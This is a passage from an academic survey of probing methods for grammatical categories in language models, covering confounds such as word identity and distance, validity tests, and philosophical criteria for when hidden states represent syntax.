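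A probe can also fail because of a wrong assumption about form or about the proper baseline. A layer might record the part of speech for ambiguous words such as "rattle" and nothing for words whose class is obvious. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one on plain word vectors, and the comparison would suggest that the layer had added nothing. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the probe the word vector and the hidden state together, then subtracting the score it gets with the word vector alone. In RoBERTa, the usual comparison showed information about parts of speech fading in the later layers. Their method showed that the information contributed by context persisted much deeper, and that only the information already in the word vector was fading.

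Marro also has to infer a model's computation from its hidden states. A model could compute something and leave the result in a form the probe can't read, as Zhang and McCoy's small networks did when they copied sequences perfectly. Marro partly allows for this, saying that the weak results for propositions could mean either that models don't compose meanings as the theory describes or that they get similar results in another way.

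A failure is therefore most informative when the experimenter has tried linear and non-linear probes on several layers, with enough data for their accuracy to level off, and has checked that the same procedure can find the property in a system known to encode it. If the probes still do no better than they do on word vectors, this is good evidence that the model hasn't made the property easy to extract in any of the forms tested. If a linear probe fails on a single layer with a thousand examples, the result shows little about other probes, other layers or larger datasets.

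## Whether the probe reads the category or something correlated with it

Suppose a probe predicts from a verb's hidden state whether its subject is singular or plural. In English text, the last noun before the verb is very often the subject, so a probe that read that noun's number would usually be right. It would fail on "The keys to the cabinet rattle", but ordinary test sets contain few such sentences, so its score would barely drop. The information would be in the hidden state and easy to extract, but it would be about the nearest noun, not the subject. The fourth premise, that the probe reads the category itself and not a property correlated with it in the data, rules this out.

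### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. They can't observe anxiety directly, so they have to argue that a questionnaire score measures anxiety and not, for example, depression, which often occurs with it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports such an interpretation. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two kinds of evidence: convergent evidence that a measure agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant evidence that it differs from measures of other traits.

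A probe's accuracy is convergent evidence, because it shows that the probe's output agrees with human labels. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, argues that accuracy alone can't establish what a probe measures, and gives a short proof. Let T be the target property and N a nuisance property, meaning one that is distinct from T but may be correlated with it. Both are either 0 or 1. Now compare two scores:

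s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Suppose that T is 1 when a restaurant review praises the service, N is 1 when it praises the food, and α is 0.5. Under s₂, reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.5, and the others score 0 or 0.5. Every review that praises the service therefore ranks above every review that doesn't, as under s₁. Both scores have a perfect AUROC, the usual measure, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. But if somebody rewrites a review to praise the food instead of criticizing it, s₂ rises by 0.5 and s₁ stays the same.

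A larger test set of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, since neither score ever ranks two reviews wrongly. The difference shows up only when N changes and T does not. Klein therefore allows a measure of one property to correlate with a second, as long as changing the second while the first stays fixed doesn't change the score.

### Equally accurate probes that measure different mixtures

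To find out how much this matters in practice, Klein trained many linear probes on the same hidden states and compared those with about the same accuracy. The hidden states came from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and were averaged over all the tokens in each text. Klein trained 70 ordinary probes for each of four pairs of target and nuisance, varying the layer and the training method. In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the target in 90 percent of the training texts.

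Klein tested the probe on texts edited to change only the nuisance. Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset. A language model edited the other texts, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography, or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then judged each edit, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. Sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score after an edit, divided by the average gap in score between the two classes of the target. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits have no net effect, and 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.

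| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Contains a negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | Writer mentions themselves | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Each range covers only the competitive probes, those statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one, with AUROCs of roughly 0.96 or more. In the first row, rewriting what a review says about the food moved the "service" score of some probes on Qwen most of the way to the opposite verdict. Accuracy did not predict which probes were this sensitive. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

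More convergent evidence didn't help either. When the edits changed the opinion of the service, the most accurate probes all responded about as strongly as they should (0.84 to 1.19), but their sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

The two rows on product reviews help locate the cause. In natural reviews, negation occurs in 64 percent of negative reviews and 30 percent of positive ones, whereas mentions of the writer are about equally common in both. If this natural association were responsible, the probes should have been more sensitive to negation than to mentions of the writer. They were more sensitive to mentions of the writer, which correlated with the target only because of how Klein had selected the training texts. When Klein trained the probes on data in which target and nuisance were uncorrelated, the net effect mostly disappeared in three of the settings. In the restaurant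 reviews it shrank, but editing the text about food still noticeably raised the scores of some reviews and lowered those of others. The directions for service and food in the hidden states were similar there, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so even balanced training data may not fully separate the two.

A researcher who can't balance the training data can still choose among probes more carefully. Klein picked the probe that did best on cases where target and nuisance disagree, such as male nurses and female surgeons, and included some candidates that discard the nuisance direction before learning the target. For the biographies and Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.03 and reduced AUROC by only 0.002.

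The edits are the weakest part of the study. One of the two judges was the model that wrote most of them, and the judges often disagreed. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged that 12 to 22 percent had changed the opinion or a fact, or were broken text. The probes ranked much the same with and without the filter, though, so bad edits probably don't explain the spread. The study also covers only linear probes on two fairly small models, and only one named nuisance at a time.

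None of the targets is a grammatical category, but the argument applies directly if T is the grammatical number of the subject and N is the grammatical number of the nearest noun. The two are strongly correlated in ordinary text.

### Grammar without meaning

For syntax, the obvious confound is meaning. In "the dog chased the ball", anyone who knows that dogs chase balls can guess the subject without using grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tried to remove such clues in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021). They trained probes on ordinary English sentences, then tested them on sentences in which they had replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". One begins "I povicated your briticists very much". The word endings and function words remain, so each sentence has the same dependency tree as the original. A probe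 that relied only on syntax should do equally well on the ordinary and altered sentences.

The experiment used the structural probe and a variant with the same formula, trained to get the tree right instead of the distances. On the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the share of links the variant recovered was on average 15.4 percentage points lower in the nonsense sentences, though BERT still beat a baseline of static word vectors and word positions by 20.4 points. The structural probe's results were worse. They were compared with a baseline that ignores the words and always returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. On the correlation between estimated and true distances, BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 in the nonsense sentences, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking every word to the next.

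The results show that the probes relied partly on meaning. This doesn't imply that the models lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell explicitly decline to draw that conclusion. A probe trained on ordinary sentences will learn to use meaning because it helps with those sentences. The two researchers would have preferred to train probes on nonsense too, but they didn't have enough invented words. Tokenization is another possible explanation for the results. A tokenizer will usually split an invented word into several unfamiliar pieces, so the hidden states may be unlike anything in the probe's training data for reasons unrelated to meaning.

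Later evidence suggests that models keep some sensitivity to structure when the words mean nothing. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how models handle sentences with hierarchical grammars and sentences built by rules of linear word order. The models did better on the hierarchical ones. This advantage was smaller with nonsense words than with English, but it persisted across the models. This evidence is behavioural, so it can't show what the probes in the earlier study were detecting.

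*Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2023) used real words instead, replacing up to three words in a sentence with dictionary synonyms chosen to disturb the parse as little as possible. Some replacements were odd, such as "a trachea cubicle" for "a windpipe cell". Scores on syntactic probing tasks dropped considerably, and BERT was about as brittle as static word vectors, which contain no information about the rest of the sentence. This would be expected if probes on BERT also depended heavily on the particular words. However, La Malfa and colleagues tried several replacements for each sentence and recorded the most damaging one, so their figures describe the worst case.

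### Words that the probe has met before

For parts of speech, the main confound is the identity of the word. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked how well a probe could do by memorising words on 17 standard datasets for edge probing, in which a probe receives vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as the part of speech of a word or the type of link between two words. They counted the test items that had appeared in the training data, always with the same label. These made up 97 percent of the test items for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, 62 percent for types of dependency link in the same corpus, and only 3 percent for a dataset on relations between nouns.

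A probe could score highly on such a test by memorising each word's category. To test this, Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the items that a probe could answer this way and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. Judging by their figures, a linear probe for parts of speech scored about 97 percent on the trained model and 66 percent on the random one across the full Penn Treebank test set. On the remaining items, it still scored 83 percent on the trained model but only 25 percent on the random one. Most of the random model's apparent success was therefore memorisation.

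This is fairly strong evidence that the probe on BERT doesn't just look words up, but a subtler form of the same confound remains possible. The probe will classify a word missing from its training data as a noun if the word's hidden state resembles those of known nouns, and that resemblance may reflect similar meaning. The random-label control that Bondielli and colleagues used to check for word identity can't detect this either, because meaning helps a probe predict the real labels but not the random ones.

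The filtered results were much weaker for the task of deciding whether two words are linked at all. A linear probe scored 64 percent on the trained BERT and 63 percent on the random one, probably because it received the average of the two words' vectors. A linear function of an average can only add up what each word contributes separately, so it can't check whether the two fit together. A non-linear probe scored 87 percent on the trained model and 80 percent on the random one.

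### Distance in the sentence

Most links in a dependency tree join words that are close together, so closeness is a natural confound for any probe that looks for links. In August 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues examined which properties of a link best predicted whether structural probes and Polar Probes would find it. They considered the distance between the two words in the sentence, the link's depth in the tree, and how predictable the words were to the language model. On ordinary English text, accuracy fell with distance and depth, and predictability made very little difference.

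Long links also tend to differ from short ones in other ways, so they built 80,000 artificial sentences to vary these properties separately. They inserted adverbs to lengthen the link between subject and verb without adding another noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Separating the subject and verb by three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

That result alone has two explanations. The probe may be adding some distance in the sentence to its estimate of distance in the tree, as the score s₂ above does. Or the model may encode long links less clearly, in which case the probe is reading the hidden states correctly. The errors on sentences with an attractor suggest that the first explanation is at least partly right. With a single prepositional phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet", the Polar Probe often linked the verb both to its subject and to the noun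 beside it, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. It did worse when that noun had the same number as the subject, and also when the verb had the wrong number. So the probe seems to respond to closeness and matching number as well as to the link itself. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT. The original structural probe was therefore illustrated with a favourable case, since its pictures showed BERT's trees keeping subject and verb together across several attractors.

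Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that the training data are partly responsible, because so many of the links in them join neighbouring words. They also mention that a linear probe would distort a non-linear code, and that the models may not encode every tree correctly. The probes were still far more accurate overall than a baseline that links neighbours, so they can't be detecting only how close words are.

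Probes had trouble with nonsense words but not with unexpected real words. This is probably because an unexpected word in ordinary text still has a familiar meaning and usually a familiar part of speech, both of which the probe can use, whereas an invented word has no meaning.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, broke the structural probe's score down by type of link. The 42 types in the Penn Treebank differed enormously. The probe recovered the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was eaten", very reliably. It did poorly on the link between two clauses in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", although the two types are about equally common. Three quantities accounted for 74 percent of the variance among types in BERT:

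predicted score = 1.045 − 0.252 D + 0.163 S − 0.082 H

D is the average logarithm of the distance between the two words, S is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and H measures how varied the heads are. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the distance between the words in every link of a type lowers the predicted score by about 17 percentage points.

H is an entropy in which similar words count as partly the same. For a type of link with two equally common heads, H is 1 bit if the heads have nothing in common and 0 if their word vectors point in the same direction. Each additional bit of H lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. Vigneaux and colleagues got similar results for four other models, but not for a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, so the pattern doesn't come from the probe alone.

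The effect of H bears on the fourth premise. A probe that read an abstract relation such as "head of" should find it equally easily whether the heads are much alike or very different. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect as a measurable limit on abstraction in language models, and suggest that the models identify relations through the specific words involved. The regression can't establish this by itself, because it has only 42 data points and types of link with varied heads may also be harder for other reasons. But the effect does mean that an overall score of 80 percent averages over relations that the probe almost always finds and others that it often misses.

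### Taking the word out of the score

When a probe may be reading word identity instead of the category, one remedy is the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, which measures only what a hidden state adds to the word's context-free vector. They used it to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that probes for parts of speech do better on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second because words are easier to identify there. Simply subtracting the word vector's score from the hidden state's gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half the gap between the layers came from information about the word itself. For types of dependency link, the gap shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so the first layer does make more grammatical information available than the second, but by a smaller margin than subtraction suggested.

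Conditional probing controls only for what the experimenter supplies alongside the hidden state. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare several properties at once by reversing the direction of the probe. They begin with an imaginary probe that predicts the grammatical category of each word with 85 percent accuracy. Many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so even if the hidden states contained only the identity of the current word, a probe could learn that "cabinet" is a noun and "the" a determiner, and reach about the same accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues' lookup table, which used no hidden states, got 86 percent. A probe could therefore reach 85 percent whether the model encodes grammatical category or only word identity.

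The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues predicts the hidden state from properties of the text. They fit a linear regression on all the properties together and calculate the share of the variance in the hidden states that it leaves unexplained. Then they remove one group of properties, refit, and see how much that share rises. Suppose the full regression leaves 60 percent unexplained. If the figure is still 60 without the grammatical categories, the categories add nothing to what the other properties, including the words themselves, explain. If it rises to 63, then 3 percent of the variance is explained by grammatical category and by nothing else in the regression.

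This regression can give very different results from ordinary probing. In a speech model that Shen and colleagues had trained further to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from the top layers well above chance. Yet removing the speech sounds from the regression for those layers made almost no difference, while removing the speaker's identity left nearly everything unexplained.

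For grammar, Shen and colleagues compared two groups of properties in BERT and in two versions of the speech model wav2vec2. The lexical group was a static vector for each word, and the syntactic group included part of speech, type of dependency link and depth in the tree. Removing either group left more variance unexplained in every model, and removing the lexical group had the larger effect. They conclude that correlations with words don't entirely explain the success of syntactic probes.

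The relative size of the two effects means little, as they acknowledge, because the lexical group contains many more numbers. When they cut that group from 100 dimensions to 25 for one speech model, its contribution fell to 57 percent of its original size. The evidence for a separate syntactic effect is also weaker than it looks. Their syntactic group includes the word's position and the length of the sentence, which are confounds for a claim about syntax, and removing the group removes them too. Their static vectors also represent word identity imperfectly. A linear probe predicted part of speech from them with 63 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent for the lookup table, though on different text. Some of the effect attributed to part of speech in the regression may therefore come from information about the word that the static vectors missed.

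### How much separation to ask for

All these tests treat meaning, position and word identity as confounds. One might reply that real categories are mixed with these things. Nouns tend to name objects, and English subjects tend to come before the verb and refer to whoever is acting. Kennedy made this argument to defend her results on raising and control verbs. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell disagree, pointing out that generative grammar defines grammaticality as distinct from meaning. Anyone who claims that a model has learned syntax in that sense needs evidence that still holds when meaning is removed.

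There is some evidence that models themselves mix categories with words. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, averaged the hidden states of a word in each of its classes, such as "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb, and split each average into parts:

average = overall mean + word + class + interaction

If the vector for "walk" as a verb were just a part for "walk" plus a part shared by all verbs, the interaction between word and class would be zero. In six pretrained Transformers, the interaction was consistently present, grew from layer to layer, and contained information about the class beyond what its members had in common. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages. They detected a tiny interaction in 45 percent of those runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance, even though words and classes in these languages combined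 by simple addition. So part of what marks "walk" as a verb may be specific to "walk", and a test limited to signals common to all verbs would miss it.

This is a good reason not to demand a category free of all correlations, and discriminant evidence doesn't demand one. It requires the score to stay the same when the nuisance changes and the category doesn't. That requirement makes sense only if the nuisance can change without changing the category, which is sometimes impossible. Negation is part of how people express a bad opinion, and some of Klein's edits sharpened the opinion when they removed the negation. In "the dog chased the cat", swapping the nouns changes which one is the subject, so a probe for subjects should respond to word order in such sentences.

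Other correlates of subjecthood clearly can vary independently of it. In "the keys were dropped by the guard", the subject isn't the one acting. In a sentence that begins "the keys to the cabinet", "keys" is still the subject if "cabinet" becomes plural or if "quickly and silently" is added before the verb. If a probe loses the link between subject and verb because of those two adverbs, the fact that subjects usually stand next to their verbs doesn't excuse the error.

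## When an internal state counts as representing a category

A probe for grammatical number could pass all the tests described so far without establishing the fifth premise, that the hidden state represents the category. Researchers mean at least two very different things by "represents".

In machine learning, a representation is usually just a hidden state. BERT has a representation of "keys" in this sense once it computes a vector for the word, whatever the vector contains. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the term for states that help explain what a system does. According to *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), the philosophers' sense supports counterfactual claims, such as that a model would have chosen the wrong verb if it had not represented the subject as plural. The claim is about a component of the model, so it doesn't imply that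 the whole model believes or understands anything.

The fifth premise is worth arguing about only if "represent" is used in the philosophers' sense. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière expect any good account of representation in neural networks to separate content from mere correlation, explain how a state can be wrong, identify the states that carry the content, and help predict what happens when someone changes them. A probe's accuracy does none of this without further assumptions.

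### Trivially true or trivially false

Buder-Gröndahl argues in *Linguistic representations in large language models* that the claim that language models have linguistic representations is trivially true on some readings of "linguistic representation" and trivially false on others. He thinks the claim is informative only on a reading between these, and that such a reading is harder to find than expected.

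Some definitions of "represent" would settle whether a model represents a category without any need for an experiment. If a state represents a tree whenever some function can recover the tree from it, then hidden states would represent every property that anyone can compute from text, including the UD tree, the SUD tree and the number of vowels, because hidden states nearly always identify the text. If a state represents a tree only when it has the parts of a tree, with labelled nodes and branches between them, then no model would represent trees, because a list of 4,096 numbers has no such parts. The answer is also no if representing a noun phrase requires having the concept of one, as a linguist does.

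The question is hard partly because "representation" has two meanings in linguistics too. Many generative linguists think a syntax tree describes the form of the speaker's own mental state. In philosophy, a representation is normally about something else, as a map is about a town. A structural probe might support the claim that BERT's vectors are arranged like a tree or the claim that they carry the information that the sentence has a certain structure, but each claim needs different evidence.

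### Three criteria and a sentence about waltzes

Harding looks for the middle ground by turning conditions that philosophers already widely accept into tests. In her main example, which is imaginary, developers have trained BERT further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. Harding asks what would have to be true inside BERT for the researcher to be right.

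She divides the model at some hidden state. The earlier part computes h(s) from the input s, and the later part computes the output from h(s). The model also has a task, which comes with a measure of how good each output is. On her account, the hidden states represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the hidden states carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
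- Misrepresentation: a hidden state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

Harding motivates these criteria with the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of varitel semantics. On that theory, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about the property that helps explain how the system performs a function that selection or learning has stabilised. Misrepresentation matters because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. If the explanation of "waltzes" is true, BERT made its error because an internal state misrepresented the word's part of speech.

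Under the second criterion, a state represents something only if the model uses that state. The claim that a state represents plurality (the fifth premise) therefore includes the claim that the model uses it (the sixth). A researcher who means "represents" in this sense can't establish the fifth premise without also establishing the sixth.

The test for Information is a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on new text is below some threshold. A low loss guarantees that the mutual information is high. Harding's definition puts no limit on the probe, so almost any hidden state will pass for almost any grammatical property. Whether a state counts as representing a property therefore depends mostly on the other two criteria.

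### Whose reading of the state counts

It isn't clear how much information a single hidden state carries. Mutual information is defined over many cases, and a single state doesn't vary, so its mutual information with anything is zero. This complicates the obvious test for Use, which is to remove the information about part of speech from one hidden state and check whether the output gets worse.

The same is true of any message. One signal flag on a ship tells an observer nothing without the code that links flags to meanings. For hidden states, Harding uses a successful probe as the code. The probe has learned from the whole collection of states how they go with labels, so it can interpret one of them. She defines the information that h(s) carries relative to a probe g as

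−H(g(h(s)))

where H is the entropy of the probabilities that the probe gives to the labels. If the only labels are noun and verb and the probe gives each 50 percent, the entropy is 1 bit, and the state is as uninformative as it can be. At 90 and 10 percent the entropy is 0.47 bits, and when the probe is certain it is zero. The definition doesn't depend on whether the probe is right. A state that makes the probe 90 percent confident that "waltzes" is a verb carries as much information, in this sense, as one that makes it 90 percent confident of "noun". This is useful, because a state needs a definite interpretation before the interpretation can be wrong.

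However, whether a state represents a category depends on how the rest of the model uses it, and experimenters cannot read that directly from the model. We know every multiplication in the later layers, but not how these operations combine to process nouns. Those layers also have no separate part-of-speech classifier whose outputs we could record, since they process many properties at the same time.

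Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for the later layers. She imagines a set G of all probes that are plausible proxies for how the rest of the model could decode the property. A probe in G must be successful and fit what is known about the part of the model it stands for. If that part is linear, for example, the probe should be linear too. At any given level of success, G should contain only the simplest probes.

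This changes the purpose of the dispute over how powerful a probe should be. On Harding's interpretation, Hewitt and Liang's control task narrows down G, on the assumption that the later layers don't use the information by memorising. So a probe should be about as powerful as whatever reads the state, and the right level may differ from layer to layer. She distinguishes this from using probes to find promising layers. A very weak probe may be best for that, even if the model itself reads the information non-linearly.

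### Removing and correcting information

With proxies in place, Harding can define the intervention that tests Use. Let a be a function that changes a hidden state. It meets the "ablate" condition if, for every probe g in G,

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

Every proxy probe's prediction of the property must become less certain. If one probe's confidence in "noun" drops from 90 to 70 percent, the entropy of its prediction rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits, which meets the requirement for that probe. Requiring this of all the probes guards against a false negative, in which the change makes one probe less certain but leaves intact the information that later layers use.

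The intervention also has to leave everything else about the state unchanged. Harding illustrates why with the sentence "The man with the children waves at us", where BERT has to fill in a blank in place of the verb. It correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose that an experimenter removes the information about the number of the nouns, and BERT now gives the two forms roughly equal probability. This looks like proof that it was using number. But if the same change also scrambled the information about the parse, BERT might have lost track of which noun was the subject. Harding therefore adds a control condition. For every other property Y, and every proxy g_Y for that property,

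D(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The model uses the information on input s if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter makes the state more accurate. If p is the true label distribution, which for "waltzes" puts all the probability on "noun", the intervention has to bring every proxy closer to it:

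D(p ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(p ‖ g(h(s)))

Harding calls an intervention "correct" if it meets both this condition and the control condition. If a correct intervention improves the output, Harding says that the state misrepresents the property. In the example, the experimenter shifts the state so that the proxies move towards "noun". If the researcher's explanation is right about that state, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

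The explanation is about what BERT would have done if this hidden state had been right. Copying in the state from a sentence where "waltzes" is obviously a noun might seem simpler, but it shows what BERT does with a state from a different case. The copied state could differ in other ways too, and the experimenter would have to assume that it didn't also misrepresent the word.

Two of these definitions have awkward consequences if taken literally. Suppose the proxies assign a 90 percent probability to "waltzes" being a verb. An ablate intervention lowers that probability, so BERT is probably less likely to reject the sentence, and its output improves. By the definition of Use, BERT then isn't using the information on this sentence, even though using it supposedly caused the error. The natural fix is to judge Use by average performance over the whole task, not sentence by sentence.

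The other problem is that the test for misrepresentation doesn't require the state to have been wrong. Suppose the proxies already assign "noun" a probability of 80 percent, and raising this to 95 percent may improve BERT's output. If it does, the original state counts as a misrepresentation, even though every proxy rated the right label most probable. "Uncertainty" would be a more natural term for this. The test could also require that the proxies initially rate a wrong label most probable.

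### The trouble with changing one thing

Nobody can train a probe for every property a sentence has, so in practice the control condition covers a chosen list. Harding recommends a long one, since extra probes are cheap, and would include any property that appears in a rival explanation of the model's behaviour. For everything not on the list, the experimenter can look for the smallest change to the state that does the job. One way to find such a change is to adjust the state step by step so as to reduce

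loss for Z + Σ λ_Y × (change in the predictions for Y)

where Z is the property of interest, the sum runs over the controlled properties, and the weight λ_Y determines how strongly to protect each of them. It also helps to compare the side effects with those of a random change of the same size.

Some properties depend on one another, and a longer list doesn't solve that problem. For example, "waltzes" is the object of "danced" if it is a noun, but can't be if it is a verb. An intervention that changes the part of speech but preserves the parse would make the state represent an impossible sentence, and the model's response might not be informative. The control condition should therefore exempt whatever has to change along with the category. Deciding what that includes requires a theory of grammar, so the experimenter again relies on the second premise, that the labels capture the category.

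Some properties are separate in principle but so closely correlated in the training text that no intervention changes one without the other. Harding accepts that in some of these cases there is no fact about which property the state represents. She also accepts that representation comes in degrees, because real interventions only approximate her conditions. She thinks the threshold for counting as a representation should depend on what the researcher is trying to explain.

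### Trying the criteria on hard cases

Hardly anyone would say that the text of a sentence represents its own parse before any model has processed it. Yet the text passes the Information test, because a parser can compute the tree from it. It arguably passes the Use test too, since obscuring which word is the subject makes a model's predictions worse.

The criteria can exclude this case only by restricting the decoders. Harding suggests, for a different reason, that experimenters could judge an intervention by its effect on each later layer in turn, as though only that layer read the state. A single layer could hardly parse a sentence from scratch, so a decoder standing in for it would fail, and the text would not represent the tree. The text might still represent that "keys" is plural, which a very simple function can determine from the word. To exclude the case, the restriction must also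 apply to the Information criterion, where Harding doesn't impose it.

The criteria work better for an untrained network. A probe can do very well on its hidden states, but the network's output is already poor, so removing information from those states can't make it worse on average. The states therefore fail the Use criterion.

The answer is less clear if somebody freezes the random layers and trains new ones on top, because the new layers could learn to use whatever grammatical information the random ones happen to preserve. Some philosophers think a state's content depends mainly on the system that uses it, and they could accept that the random layers' states now represent grammar. Others emphasise how the state was produced, and could object that nothing shaped the random layers to carry this information. Harding intends her criteria to suit both views, so they don't settle this disagreement.

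A state may also be decodable even if nothing uses it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ in colour, and their colours happen to match some pattern in the person's surroundings. An observer could read the pattern off the colours, but no process in the brain responds to them, so they don't represent anything. A language model equivalent would be a direction in the final hidden state that marks plural subjects perfectly but has no effect on the word probabilities. A probe would score 100 percent on it, but the direction would rightly fail Use. In practice this case is hard to recognise, because an intervention can also have no effect when another part of the model holds a copy of the information.

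The most difficult case is a state that the model uses but that only approximates the category. For example, a model might choose verb forms using a signal that tracks the grammatical number of the nearest preceding noun. This signal matches the subject's number most of the time, so removing it makes the predictions worse. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", the signal is singular, and changing it to plural improves the prediction. One could conclude either that the signal represents the subject's number and is wrong here, or that it correctly represents the nearest noun's number but the model relies on the wrong noun.

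Harding's control condition should distinguish these two descriptions, because it requires a correct intervention on the subject's number to leave information about the nearest noun unchanged. But this model has only one signal for both, so no such intervention exists and the signal's content is indeterminate.

Williams discusses Shea's account, which could break the tie. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past, and the habit persisted because those things were usually flies or other food. On this account, that history makes catching food the frog's task, so snapping at something inedible is a failure. By the same reasoning, if training preserved the signal because it usually matched the subject, and therefore the verb, the signal is about the subject and is wrong in the sentence about the keys. This argument depends on the model's training history, which a probe or an intervention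 on the finished model can't reveal.

### Whether a tree-shaped geometry is enough

The structural probe seems to offer more than an ordinary classifier, because it finds a geometry that resembles the syntax tree. Many philosophers hold that representation depends at least partly on such resemblance. A structural correspondence pairs internal items with external ones so that relations among the internal items preserve the pattern of relations among the external ones. The two sets of relations can differ in kind. In a rat's brain, for example, each place cell is most active at a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to have strong excitatory connections, so the connections correspond to distances in space. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this correspondence to find the shortest route to a goal.

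When a structural probe succeeds, hidden states correspond to words, and distances between the states correspond to distances in the sentence's syntax tree. Anders Søgaard has used similar correspondences as grounds for attributing content about the real world to language models. Williams thinks the correspondence isn't sufficient, because with enough freedom to choose the items and relations, one can match almost any structure to almost any other.

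The structural probe uses one matrix for all sentences, which allows much less freedom than that, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Williams's second worry does apply. States may match one structure only because it resembles another, and the match with that other structure may be what explains the model's behaviour. For example, hidden states for colour words modestly match the similarities among colours, but perhaps only because people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts. Similarly, the geometry could match a UD tree because it matches another kind of tree, or because it reflects which words tend to occur together.

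Williams argues that a correspondence supports representation only if the system exploits it. The system does so when later processing is sensitive to the internal relations and the system's success depends on how well those relations match the external structure.

The first part is at least possible for the structural probe. Expanding its formula gives

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = ‖Bh_i‖² + ‖Bh_j‖² − 2 (Bh_i)·(Bh_j)

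The last term multiplies two hidden states together after a linear map, and self-attention computes its scores in much the same way. So a layer could in principle give more weight to words that are close in the tree, though the probe doesn't show that any layer does.

For the second part, Williams proposes changing the geometry to strengthen one correspondence at a time and comparing the effects on performance. In the sentence about the keys, "rattle" is closest to "keys" in the tree but closest to "cabinet" in word order. If moving the vectors towards the tree distances improved verb prediction more than moving them towards the word-order distances, that would be good evidence that the model exploits the match with the tree. This result probably wouldn't favour UD over SUD, because "keys" and "rattle" are one link apart in both.

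Chen, Gan and colleagues did a similar experiment for geography in *More than Correlation* (2023). They used a probe to locate a city's coordinates in the hidden states of two models. When they pushed the hidden states away from the true coordinates, the models got worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they tested only whether the hidden states match real space, not whether they match an alternative such as the statistics of place names.

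#### What counts as success

Harding lets the experimenter choose the task, whereas Williams derives it from the model's training. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gives high probability to likely words, whether or not they are true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw", then "Warsaw" would still be a successful answer. Most chatbots are also trained on human ratings, which reward answers partly for being true, so for them the same answer would be a failure.

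Whether a state misrepresents a grammatical category depends on what the model is supposed to be doing. People sometimes make the verb agree with the wrong noun and write "the key to the cabinets rattle". Suppose a model's internal state marks the subject of this sentence as plural. If the model's task is to predict text, "rattle" is the right prediction here, and correcting the state would make the prediction worse, so the state would not count as misrepresenting the subject's number. If the task is to produce grammatical English, it would. A model can also use an accurate representation of the subject to predict such errors.

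### What the criteria leave open

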